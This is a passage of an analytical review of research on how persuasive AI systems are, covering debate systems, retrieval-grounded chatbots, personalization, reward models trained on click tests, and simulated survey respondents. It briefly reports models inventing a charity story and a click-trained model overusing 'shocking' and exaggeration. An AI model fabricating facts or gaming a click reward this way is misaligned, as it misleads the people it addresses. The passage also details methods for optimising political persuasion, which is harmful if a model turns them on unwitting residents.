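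*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which was built for American school and college competitions. Its library is closer to the one in the claim. In policy debate, two teams argue over a specific plan and support their arguments with "cards". Each card contains a long quotation from a source such as a journal article, government report or news story, with a full citation and a one-line summary of what it is meant to prove. DeepDebater searches more than 3 million cards that students have used in tournaments, and may go through hundreds for one argument.

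Five coaches with more than ten years' experience each rated three of DeepDebater's arguments and three by human debaters on the same topic, without knowing which were which. They gave DeepDebater's arguments 4.3 out of 5 for quality and the human ones 3.7. DeepDebater's summaries also scored higher for faithfulness to the quoted sources (4.8 against 4.1).

The human arguments came from the same collection that DeepDebater searched, so of these studies, this one comes closest to giving both sides the same evidence. It still wasn't a fair contest, because each student had worked with the cards they or their team could find, while DeepDebater could search what thousands of students had collected. The cards also reflect years of human work finding and highlighting useful passages. With only three arguments on each side, one weak human argument could account for much of the difference.

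Roush and colleagues also ran 20 simulated debates in which DeepDebater faced opening cases that people had written. Gemini judged the debates and gave DeepDebater 17 wins. Using Claude or GPT-4.1 as the judge changed the win rate by no more than 5 percentage points. But no live debater defended the human cases. Gemini also often cited the quality and density of DeepDebater's evidence as a reason for its decisions, and model judges tend to give signs of credibility more weight than people do, as the first section noted.

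### Replacing invented facts with real ones

Debate systems usually choose their evidence before writing. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes PersuaBot, a chatbot that first drafts a persuasive reply without retrieved evidence and then corrects the factual errors in it.

When asked to raise money for Save the Children, a model invented a story about Maria, a poor girl whom the charity had helped return to school. A conventional fact-checking system would delete the story, making the reply more accurate but removing the part most likely to move a reader. PersuaBot instead identifies the story's purpose, which here was to show the charity's effect on one child, and searches the charity's website for a real story that does the same. It found one about Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a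 landmine in Yemen. If it finds nothing suitable, it drops that part of the reply.

The researchers first tested PersuaBot on users simulated by a language model, some easy to persuade and some hostile. The tests covered three tasks (raising donations, promoting travel to Japan and giving health advice) and two underlying models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3), for a total of 12 comparisons. Crowd workers checked the claims and rated how persuasive the chatbots were.

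| Chatbot | Average share of claims that the documents supported | Average rated persuasiveness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model without documents | 82% | 3.9 |
| PersuaBot | 95% | 3.9 |

PersuaBot was more accurate than the unaided model in all 12 comparisons. It was rated more persuasive in five, less persuasive in five and equally persuasive in two. A third chatbot, designed to answer questions accurately from documents, was rated less persuasive than the unaided model in every comparison, with an average rating of 3.2. One user complained of having to coax it into saying anything good about the charity.

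The researchers then asked 160 crowd workers to chat with one of four chatbots about donating. Those who talked to PersuaBot rated its persuasiveness 3.9, compared with 3.5 for GPT-3.5 alone. With 40 people per chatbot and widely spread ratings, that difference is slightly too small to rule out chance. The gain in accuracy was much clearer, with the share of accurate claims rising from 76% to 94%.

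These results fit the previous section's prediction that retrieval could make an argument more truthful without changing its effect. But the workers were playing a role, and Furumai and colleagues did not measure their attitudes or ask them for money. A claim counted as accurate if it matched the charity's own website, which is unlikely to mention the charity's failures.

### The same model with and without documents

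No published experiment appears to have compared a model's effect on people's attitudes with and without web search. Existing comparisons use verdicts, ratings or automatic scores.

| Comparison | Without documents | With documents | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Debate with and without its Searcher | 0.88 | 2.12 | Points out of 3 from a model judge |
| GPT-4o with and without debate transcripts in its prompt | 0.757 | 0.761 | Automatic score for persuasive appeal, from 0 to 1 |
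| GPT-3.5 alone and as part of PersuaBot | 3.5 | 3.9 | Users' ratings out of 5 |
| GPT-4o as a legal advocate | 39% | 61% | Share of verdicts from model judges |
| GPT-5.1 as a legal advocate | 46% | 54% | Share of verdicts from model judges |

Agent4Debate shows the largest gain. In 20 debates between the full system and a version without the Searcher, the full system won 2.79 of the 3 points for use of sources but only 1.54 for language. Removing the Analyzer or the Reviewer weakened the system much less. But the overall verdict depends partly on the use of sources, so a system that cites nothing is bound to do badly even if citations persuade no one.

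Search alone did not make a strong debater. A simpler system with the same search engine and model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost to Agent4Debate, 0.38 points to 2.62.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the transcripts had almost no effect on persuasive appeal. The score rose slightly for GPT-4o and fell for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, while factual grounding scores roughly tripled for all three models. These results and the low ratings of the chatbot that only answered from documents are fairly consistent evidence that adding documents does little for persuasion unless the system also works out how to use them.

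Suttle and Lillis (2026) make the legal comparison in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so that both sides had a serious argument. A model wrote arguments for one party after reading the facts and the central legal question, either alone or with a summary of the arguments from the real case. The model with the summary then argued against the same model without it, before four different model judges.

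The advocate with the summary won between 51% and 68% of the verdicts in each of the eight pairings of advocate and judge. Only one of the eight results was clearly beyond chance on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that winning all eight pairings would be very unlikely if the summaries made no difference (p = 0.004), but the four judges seem to have read the same pairs of texts. If so, the results are not independent and the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

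The summaries also covered both sides, so an advocate could benefit from anticipating its opponent's arguments as well as from improving its own. They were already in the prompt, so the experiment measured the value of having the right material without the difficulty of finding it, and a real search would probably help less.

GPT-4o gained more from the summaries than the newer GPT-5.1, whose gain was too small to distinguish from chance even with all four judges combined. A capable model can presumably work out many of the main legal arguments from the facts, but it could not work out the results of a campaign's private leaflet trial.

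### Using scientific evidence honestly

These systems searched newspapers, the web, old debates, students' cards and the websites of organisations with something to promote. None of the systems had a library made up mainly of scientific studies, so their results are weak evidence of whether a model can read research well enough to argue from it.

In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on some of the skills involved. Given a claim and a relevant piece of scientific evidence, both models correctly judged whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim about 86% of the time. At that rate, a model that retrieved 20 relevant bus studies would misjudge about three of them.

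o3 was 99% accurate at deciding whether a sentence supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither, but that figure overstates how well it found relevant evidence. In 98% of the examples the sentence did neither, so a program that always gave that answer would have been 98% accurate. On a measure that depends more on recognising the rare relevant sentences, o3 scored 50 out of 100.

The models did worst at understanding replies to criticism. They had to decide whether sentences from researchers' replies to peer reviewers accepted the criticism, disputed it or did neither. o3 was right 49.5% of the time, and Gemini was right 32.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A model that cannot tell a concession from a counter-argument will have trouble answering objections.

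Both models date from 2025, and those available at the end of 2026 are probably much better at these tasks. Training could also reduce the weaknesses. After training on worked examples of scientific reasoning, a very small version of Llama classified the replies better than o3 did.

Retrieval reduces invented sources because the system can require every claim to cite a real document, but the claim may still be wrong. About 6% of PersuaBot's claims in conversations with real people lacked support. Its creators also found that a model given too few facts may invent some. When simulated users were hostile, the chatbot that answered from documents was sometimes less accurate than the same model without documents.

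Selective citation is harder to prevent, because these systems are designed to cite selectively. As Slonim explained in Scientific American, Project Debater looked for passages that were relevant, made an argument and supported its side. It retrieved opposing evidence only to prepare its replies. Debaters are supposed to work this way, and their audience knows that the other side will speak next, but residents who receive a leaflet about buses hear from only one side.

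The same filter handles conflicting studies poorly. Suppose a trial with 4,000 randomly chosen teenagers found that free travel had no effect on employment, while a survey of 60 bus users found a large one. A system that sorts by stance would keep the survey and discard the trial. None of the studies discussed here tested whether a model gives more weight to the better evidence. A scientist on an expert team would probably object to using the survey, which would make the team's argument more honest, though perhaps less persuasive.

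### What judges' preferences can show

The debate systems' successes have mostly been with judges, who usually read both sides and pick the better performance. They can do this without changing their opinion about the subject. A resident deciding what to think about buses has a different task, and reads one leaflet without ever seeing the alternative.

Judges also disagree with one another. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same party was more likely to persuade a judge, and they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, slightly more than expected by chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 as the best of four advocates. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate did. When the researchers reversed the order of the arguments, the four model judges used in the test of the summaries changed between 16% and 27% of their decisions.

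In the Agent4Debate experiment, the automatic judge's verdicts matched the human judges' 56% of the time across all debates, and 66% when no humans were debating. The human judges agreed with one another 73% of the time. Automatic verdicts are therefore least reliable in debates between people and models, which are the ones that matter for comparing the two.

Judges' preferences are still useful for identifying clearly bad systems. Experienced debaters never chose the model with transcripts pasted into its prompt, and crowd workers found the chatbot that answered only from documents unpersuasive, which is good reason to leave both designs out of an expensive experiment. Preferences are much less useful for estimating how far a good system would move people. DeepDebater's 85% win rate is consistent with its arguments shifting readers 5 points more than the human ones, half a point more, or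 not at all.

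## Using survey data and trial results to choose arguments

Someone writing a leaflet in favour of free youth bus travel might find a hundred accurate points in the research but have room for about four. Survey data and trial results can help them choose which points to use. Researchers have tested both kinds of evidence with language models, but much of the work on trial results comes from marketing, where success is measured by clicks or sales.

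### Fitting an argument to a population

When every household receives the same leaflet, the writer needs the argument that works best on average. Suppose a survey finds that 50% of residents worry mainly about the cost of free travel, 30% about traffic and 20% about fairness to young people. Suppose also that a leaflet moves readers by 6 points if it addresses their main worry and by 3 points otherwise.

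| Leaflet | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Cost, sent to everyone | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 |
| Traffic, sent to everyone | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.9 |
| Fairness, sent to everyone | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 |
| Each resident's main worry | 6.0 |

A writer who chose one of the three at random would average 4.0 points, so the survey adds half a point. Sending each resident the matching leaflet would add another 1.5. Both gains depend on the 3-point difference between a matching leaflet and a mismatched one. If mismatched leaflets moved readers by 5.5 points, the survey would add less than 0.1 and matching would add 0.25.

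Only a trial can measure that difference. Residents who worry about cost may distrust every budget figure. The traffic leaflet could then be more persuasive, even though fewer people care about traffic.

### Fitting an argument to one person

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested personalization in ten-minute text debates with 820 Americans. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant, with the topic and side assigned at random. In some debates, one side could see the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the topic statement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

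When GPT-4 had the personal information, its odds of increasing its opponent's agreement were 81.7% higher than those of human debaters who lacked the information (95% confidence interval 26.3% to 161.4%). Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher than those of the same human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A rise in odds sounds larger than the matching rise in people persuaded. If human debaters persuaded 30% of their opponents, GPT-4 would persuade about 44% with the information (81.7% higher odds) and about 34% without it (21.3% higher odds). That 10-point difference would be the effect of personalization. A rough calculation from the reported results suggests that the difference is close to what chance could produce with 150 debates in each condition.

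Human debaters gained no detectable advantage from the same information. They were ordinary online participants with four minutes to write an opening argument, so they had little time to work out what a profile implied. An expert team with a week and a full survey would be in a much better position.

The levers study found a much smaller benefit from personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: giving the model the participant's starting attitude and written reasons for it, training models on conversations labelled with personal details, and using a reward model (a model trained to predict how well an output will score) that took those details into account. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), while telling the model to use facts added five times as much. No personalization method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The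 average condition moved participants by 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

Differences between the two experiments could explain some of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues excluded topics that need research to discuss, which may have made facts less useful and the choice of appeal more important. In the levers study, participants could also write back for up to ten turns, and a model can adapt to someone's replies without a profile. The study therefore measured what the profile added to a conversation that was already partly personal. A leaflet can't adapt to replies, so personalization could help written arguments more, although the evidence on written messages is mixed too. Salvi and colleagues review one set of experiments in which messages fitted to psychological profiles were significantly more influential, another in which tailored political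 advertisements were slightly more persuasive, and a third in which GPT-4's use of demographic and political data made no significant difference.

Advertising experts did about as well as a model when both wrote for a personality type. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people advertisements written for readers who scored high on openness or neuroticism. Readers with the matching personality chose the model's version 51.1% of the time. In a second study, 800 people compared advertisements built on general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and chose the model's version 59.1% of the time. The second study also used images, so the larger lead may not come from dropping personalization. Both studies measured which advertisement people preferred, not whether it changed their minds.

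### Persuading without finding out what people know

A skilled canvasser asks questions before arguing. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model does the same. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe and want.)

In their game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three outcomes, making nine facts in all, and the listener is missing four of them. The persuader can win by revealing two particular facts, but revealing all four fails because a fully informed listener would prefer a different proposal. The persuader therefore has to know what the listener values and already knows in order to choose which facts to reveal. The persuader could see this information in one condition and had to ask for it in the other.

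The first experiment used a software listener that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see the listener's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance when it had to discover them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

The next two experiments used human listeners, who played assigned roles in one and acted on their own values in the other. o3 out-persuaded the human persuaders, but its lead was statistically significant only when it was shown what the listener knew or thought. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people through means such as rhetoric, without inferring what they know or think.

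This is a reason for campaigns to give the model survey data. In the last experiment, o3 had its clearest advantage when persuaders could see the listener's answers to a few related survey questions. A survey provides information that o3 failed to ask for. Newer models may ask better questions than o3, which dates from 2025, but a campaign can't question the readers of a leaflet in any case.

### Past results in the prompt

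The simplest way to use trial results is to paste them into the prompt, for instance by listing ten old leaflets with their measured effects and asking for a better one. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) tested whether such examples help a model recognise good headlines. It used 17,681 experiments from 2013 to 2015 in which the news publisher Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. In one test, for an article about gas drilling, a headline that mentioned Yoko Ono received 34 clicks from 2,734 views, while a plain one about New York's water supply received 15 from 2,675.

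The table shows how often each method picked the headline with the most clicks, from an average of about four per test.

| Method | Best headline picked |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without past results | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 with past results in the prompt | 38% to 40% |
| Linear regression on numerical representations of the headlines | 46.3% |
| A small Llama 3 model trained on past results | 46.9% |

Adding examples to the prompt barely helped, and Ye and colleagues considered GPT-4 only marginally better than guessing. Training on thousands of results helped more, perhaps because a few examples aren't enough to tell which patterns are reliable. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models can take far more examples in a prompt. The experiment therefore supports training on results, but is weaker evidence against prompting with them.

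None of the methods predicted well enough to replace live testing, so Ye and colleagues combined prediction with live testing. Their system treats the trained model's prediction as if it came from real readers. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of viewers will click a headline. The system might count this as 20 clicks from 1,000 imaginary views. If the headline then gets 10 clicks from 1,000 real views, the combined estimate is 30 clicks from 2,000 views, or 1.5%. As real views accumulate, they outweigh the prediction. The system also gives more views to headlines that are doing well or that have had too few views to judge.

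In simulations based on the Upworthy data, this combination earned 8% to 9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test when traffic was scarce and 4% to 5% more when it was plentiful. A prediction is therefore most useful when there are few people to test on. Local campaigns are usually in this position, since their entire audience might be smaller than the sample a good trial needs.

### Training on past results

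Developers can use trial results to train a model in two main ways. The model can learn to imitate texts that did well, or it can learn to predict how well a text will do and use those predictions to choose or improve new texts. The levers study tried both on Llama models.

The researchers trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Many of those conversations may have gone well because the participant was easy to persuade, in which case copying what the model said would achieve little.

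Researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to estimate how much each reply would change a participant's belief. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest estimate. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the Llama models' persuasive effect. The effect of the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method also reduced the accuracy of the models' claims by 2.2 percentage points.

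Commercial models gained much less from the same procedure, 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. They also note that the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instruction. Letting it choose between a factual reply and a story, for example, might have produced a larger gain.

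Marketing studies have tested trained models on real customers. In *Value Aligned Large Language Models*, Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra (2024) trained a model on A/B tests of email subject lines. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) reports that the model's subject lines received more clicks than human-written ones. But a subject line only has to get a reader's attention, and it is too short to contain much of an argument.

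The largest of these experiments took place on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same image and target audience, so the researchers could pair texts that differed only in wording and record which received more clicks per view.

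They used these pairs to train a reward model that gives every text a score. The standard method assumes that the scores determine how likely text A is to beat text B:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each text a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded winners. The researchers found that learning from pairs worked better than predicting click rates directly, because choosing between similar texts depends on ranking them correctly.

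Next, the language model wrote many advertisements, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring texts more likely. Two penalties limited the process:

value = score − *β* × distance from the original model − *α* × length

Here *β* and *α* set the strength of the two penalties. The *β* penalty stops the model from drifting into strange language that happens to score well, and the *α* penalty stops it from writing ever longer texts.

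In a ten-week trial in early 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, which would raise a rate of 3.0% to 3.2%. The result is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.03).

This is good evidence that trial results can improve a model's writing, since both groups had similar models and the main difference was the training on clicks. It doesn't show that a model can beat human experts, because advertisers in both groups wrote the original text and could edit or ignore the suggestions. Both models were built on a small version of Llama 2 from 2023, and a much stronger model might gain less, as the commercial models did in the levers study.

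### How training on outcomes can go wrong

A model trained to maximise clicks may learn a trick that worked in old tests and use it everywhere. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, researchers trained a model on A/B-tested headlines in the usual way, and the share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The model also exaggerated more and used a narrower vocabulary.

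The old tests can't show whether such headlines would succeed, because they measured the effect of an occasional "shocking" among ordinary headlines. Readers who see the word in nearly half of headlines will probably stop reacting to it. A headline can also attract clicks but make readers trust the article less, which would be a problem for a political campaign.

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025), in *Why it Works*, developed a way to limit this problem. A reasoning model generates possible explanations from small batches of winning and losing headlines, such as that headlines work better when they feature a particular person. The researchers keep the explanations that improve results across the whole dataset and include them in the training. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, human evaluators preferred headlines from this method 38% of the time and those from ordinary training 31.5% of the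 time. The method's headlines also contained less clickbait, although it did not target clickbait. The gains were largest when there was little training data.

In conference slides, Sudhir suggests that companies without A/B tests could use findings from academic journals or managers' experience. If that worked, scientific studies of persuasion could partly replace trial results in an evidence library. However, in the headline experiments, explanations drawn from test data improved every measure of quality at once, and neither human expertise nor a model's general knowledge did.

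The second failure comes from using records that don't come from trials. Suppose a campaign sent its cost leaflet in a week when petrol prices jumped and its climate leaflet in an ordinary week. The cost leaflet might look better only because of the petrol prices. In Loghmani's example, holiday rentals with "affordable" in the title get more bookings because they are cheap. A model trained on those bookings might use the word to advertise a luxury property.

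To show that models do learn such patterns, Loghmani used answers from a question-and-answer website for academics. Answers posted on Mondays received higher scores than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, so the greeting was associated with higher scores but had not caused them, and then trained two models on the answers. The model trained to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its own, close to the one in seven expected for one day of the week. The model trained to prefer higher-scoring answers used it in 21.2%, because it had learned to treat the greeting as an improvement.

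An experienced professional might notice that petrol prices had distorted a result, but a model trained only on leaflets and response rates has no information about petrol prices. Randomized trials avoid this kind of distortion, so a campaign's evidence library should label which results come from them.

### Forecasting results with simulated respondents

A campaign that has no trial results for its new leaflets can ask a model to predict them. One method uses simulated respondents, which are answers that a model gives in the role of survey participants. It works as follows for the buses:

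1. The prompt describes a resident, such as a 58-year-old driver who votes Conservative.
2. It presents one of the leaflets, or none, and asks how strongly this person supports free youth travel from 0 to 100.
3. The software repeats this for thousands of described residents.
4. It subtracts the average answer without a leaflet from the average answer with each leaflet.

If the averages are 50 without a leaflet and 62, 58 and 55 with the three leaflets, the predicted effects are 12, 8 and 5 points.

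Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Nature*, using 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and 469 measured effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, which are hard to beat. The predictions remained accurate for studies that weren't public before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have been only recalling results.

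The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Halving the predictions in the bus example gives 6, 4 and 2.5 points, which leaves the leaflets in the same order.

These results look much better than those of the political practitioners, whose predictions were barely better than chance, but the tasks were different. The archive covered many kinds of experiment, and it is easier to tell a strong treatment from a weak one than to rank two competent messages about the same policy. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many ways of achieving the same result, which is closer to choosing among drafts. The correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley adds that combining the model's forecasts with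 people's was more accurate than using either alone, which is encouraging for a team that works with a model.

An earlier study, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-4 with 119 experts at forecasting the results of a single large experiment about emotions and gender. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts and 0.87 for the experts' average forecasts. It was only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, so forecasting ability had improved greatly from one generation of models to the next.

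Language models have kept getting better at predicting study results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave recent models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the effects without web access. Each model was tested only on papers whose results came out after its training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. The older GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error 40% higher than Astra's on the same questions. Astra's forecasts were also nearly the right size, with an increase of 1 in the forecast corresponding to an increase of about 0.86 in the real effect.

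An error of 0.053 standard deviations, though small for an economist, may be large for a campaign. On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, it is about 1.3 points. The true effects of the campaign advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues analysed had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.4 points, depending on the election. A forecaster with errors that large could rank such advertisements only if most of the error were the same for all of them, such as overestimating each one by a point. Vivalt's papers covered a wide range of economic programmes, not competing messages, so we can't tell from them how large the errors would be among drafts of one leaflet.

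Vivalt also asked the models for a range around each forecast, and the ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict. A campaign could therefore spend its testing budget on the leaflets whose effects the model is least certain about.

Simulated answers can look convincing without responding to messages as people do, a point that *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes in its title. A set of simulated residents might match a real survey's average support and its split between drivers and non-drivers, yet react to every leaflet three times as strongly as real residents do. Comparing the simulated answers with a poll won't reveal this error, so a campaign has to compare the predicted effects with the results of real trials.

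Predictions are also less reliable about who will respond to which message. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. They reproduced 76% of the main effects, such as whether a treatment worked overall, but only 47% of the interactions, such as whether it worked better for some people than for others. Personalization depends on interactions, so a model might correctly predict that the cost leaflet is best for the city but be wrong about which residents should get the traffic leaflet instead.

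More information about each person helps models predict their answers, at least to ordinary survey questions. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* cites a project that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and then simulated their survey answers. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But few campaigns can interview residents for two hours, and the paper's own test of predicting how people react on social media had only modest success.

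### How much testing drafts is worth

A trial of several drafts improves the final argument only if the drafts really differ and the trial is precise enough to detect the differences. Suppose a persuader tests *k* drafts whose true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The expected gain from using the winner instead of a random draft is:

gain ≈ *s* × √*r* × *m*

Here *r* is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in the drafts' scores that comes from real differences rather than luck. The last term, *m*, is how far above the average the best of *k* random draws from a standard bell curve lies. It is 0.85 for 3 drafts, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100.

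With 10 drafts, a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.5, the gain is 1 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 1.1 points. Luck raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to 1.41 points, so the best of the ten will on average score about 2.2 points above the mean. Only half of that lead is real, because half of the variation in measured scores is luck. A campaign that announced the winner's test score would overstate its effect, so the winner needs a second trial with new participants.

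With a fixed number of participants, testing more drafts means fewer readers for each one. This may reduce the advantage that the formula seems to give models, which can write a hundred drafts as easily as ten. The table assumes 2,250 participants whose answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment for their starting attitudes. The drafts' true effects again have a standard deviation of 1 point.

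| Drafts tested | Participants per draft | Reliability | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 750 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 225 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 22 or 23 | 0.09 | 0.8 |

Testing a hundred drafts is hardly better than testing three. A model's speed is therefore useful only if weak drafts can be discarded before the trial, which can be done by forecasting their effects. The same formula gives the gain from picking a draft by forecast, with √*r* replaced by the correlation between the forecasts and the true effects. If that correlation were 0.3, picking the best of 100 drafts by forecast would gain about 0.8 points without any participants. Using the forecasts to choose ten of the hundred and then testing those on the 2,250 participants would gain about 1.5 points. Nobody has measured the correlation for competing drafts of a policy argument, and for practitioners'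 forecasts it seems to be close to zero.

The same test helps a human team as much as it helps a model if their drafts' effects vary equally. The team could gain more if its drafts vary more, and the levers study suggests that the newest models' drafts may be rather alike. Suppose a team writes three very different leaflets whose effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while a model writes ten similar ones with a standard deviation of 0.7. If each side tests its drafts on 2,250 people, the team gains 1.2 points and the model 0.6. Telling the model to take a different approach in each draft, such as writing about cost in one and traffic in the next, might remove the team's advantage.

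Gains of this size are small compared with the models' 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters in live chats. They would matter more in written contests, where the leads were smaller. If a team's drafts had a standard deviation of about 4 points, as the earlier rough calculation for the debaters assumed, testing just three drafts and using the best could gain more than 3 points.

### Staff writers against a model trained on their company's emails

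The experiments on past results mostly compared one model with another, or compared forecasts. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago came closer to testing professionals against a model with access to the same past results. They ran three randomized trials with Wine Access, an online wine retailer whose newsletter promotes one bottle at a time. The first trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *LLMs and e-mail marketing* (2023), became public ten days before the trial's planned start.

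Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* describes the trials, which involved about 27,500 subscribers. Some received no newsletter for two weeks, and others received newsletters written by the company's three salaried writers, by a model, or by a model with a human editor. A writer spent about three hours on each email. The writers and the model had the same facts about each wine, such as its region, vintage and tasting notes. In two of the trials, the model was also trained on five years of the company's best-performing emails. In the third, the researchers used Claude with a simple prompt and no such training.

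All three kinds of newsletter produced far more profit than sending none, and were generally indistinguishable. Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* reports that purchase rates roughly doubled. Claude did slightly better than the writers on the promoted wines, with projected annual profits of about $5.5 million compared with $5 million.

The model tied with the professional writers, who worked for the company. They did not receive the five years of emails as a prepared library, but they probably knew many of those emails and how well they had sold. If so, both sides had some access to past results. The writers do not seem to have prepared each email together, so this was closer to a test against experienced individuals than against an expert team.

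Past results did not obviously help the model either, since the version that beat the writers did not have them. The versions ran in different trials, so their results are not directly comparable, and Claude may simply have been the more capable model. The training data could also have been misleading. Some emails may have sold a lot of wine because the wine was excellent and cheap, and a model trained on the company's best sellers would then learn to imitate those emails regardless of how persuasive the writing was. Claude's email for one wine opened with its 99-point rating and $40 price, while the staff writers' version called the bottle one of the "must-have red wines of the West Coast".

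## Whether an advantage in experiments carries over to public life

The claim's last premise is that a model's advantage holds among people who did not ask for a message and get nothing for reading it, such as a resident who finds a leaflet about buses on the doormat. Wine Access's subscribers, however, had signed up for its newsletter, and researchers paid the participants in most of the other experiments.

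The argument against that premise is that people have to agree to listen, changes of opinion fade, opponents answer back, and audience size usually matters more than the strength of the message. All four points could be true without refuting the claim, because they also apply to the expert team. Suppose a model's leaflet moves its readers by 6 points and a team's moves them by 4, but only one resident in ten reads either. Across the city, the effects are 0.6 and 0.4 points. The model still leads, but a campaign might gain more from doubling the readership than from choosing the model's leaflet over the team's.

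### Getting people to listen

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. David Rand, who worked on the voter experiments described below, says that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

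Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought advertisements on Meta to measure how many people would talk with a chatbot. The first offered no payment, cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. The second offered $1 for a conversation and reached 8,253 users. It led to 102 conversations, and 73 of them contained at least two messages from the user, which is fewer than one for every hundred people who saw the offer.

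Most people ignore most online advertisements, so the low response may have little to do with AI. But people have to agree to talk to a chatbot, whereas they can be shown a video advertisement that they cannot skip. Judging from the transcripts, people recruited through Meta also seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than paid survey participants.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each person persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. These figures depend on assumptions that strongly favour the chatbot. The researchers assumed that its conversations would work as well outside a survey as in one, but that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect. That was the lowest answer from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they had asked. The median answer, 14%, would reduce the advertisement's cost to about $7 per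 person persuaded, making the chatbot much more expensive.

People do not seem to reject an argument just because a machine makes it. In the same study, a chatbot that identified itself as AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing arguments when they thought the arguments came from AI. But everyone in these experiments had already agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research of this kind leaves aside whether people regard political outreach by AI as legitimate.

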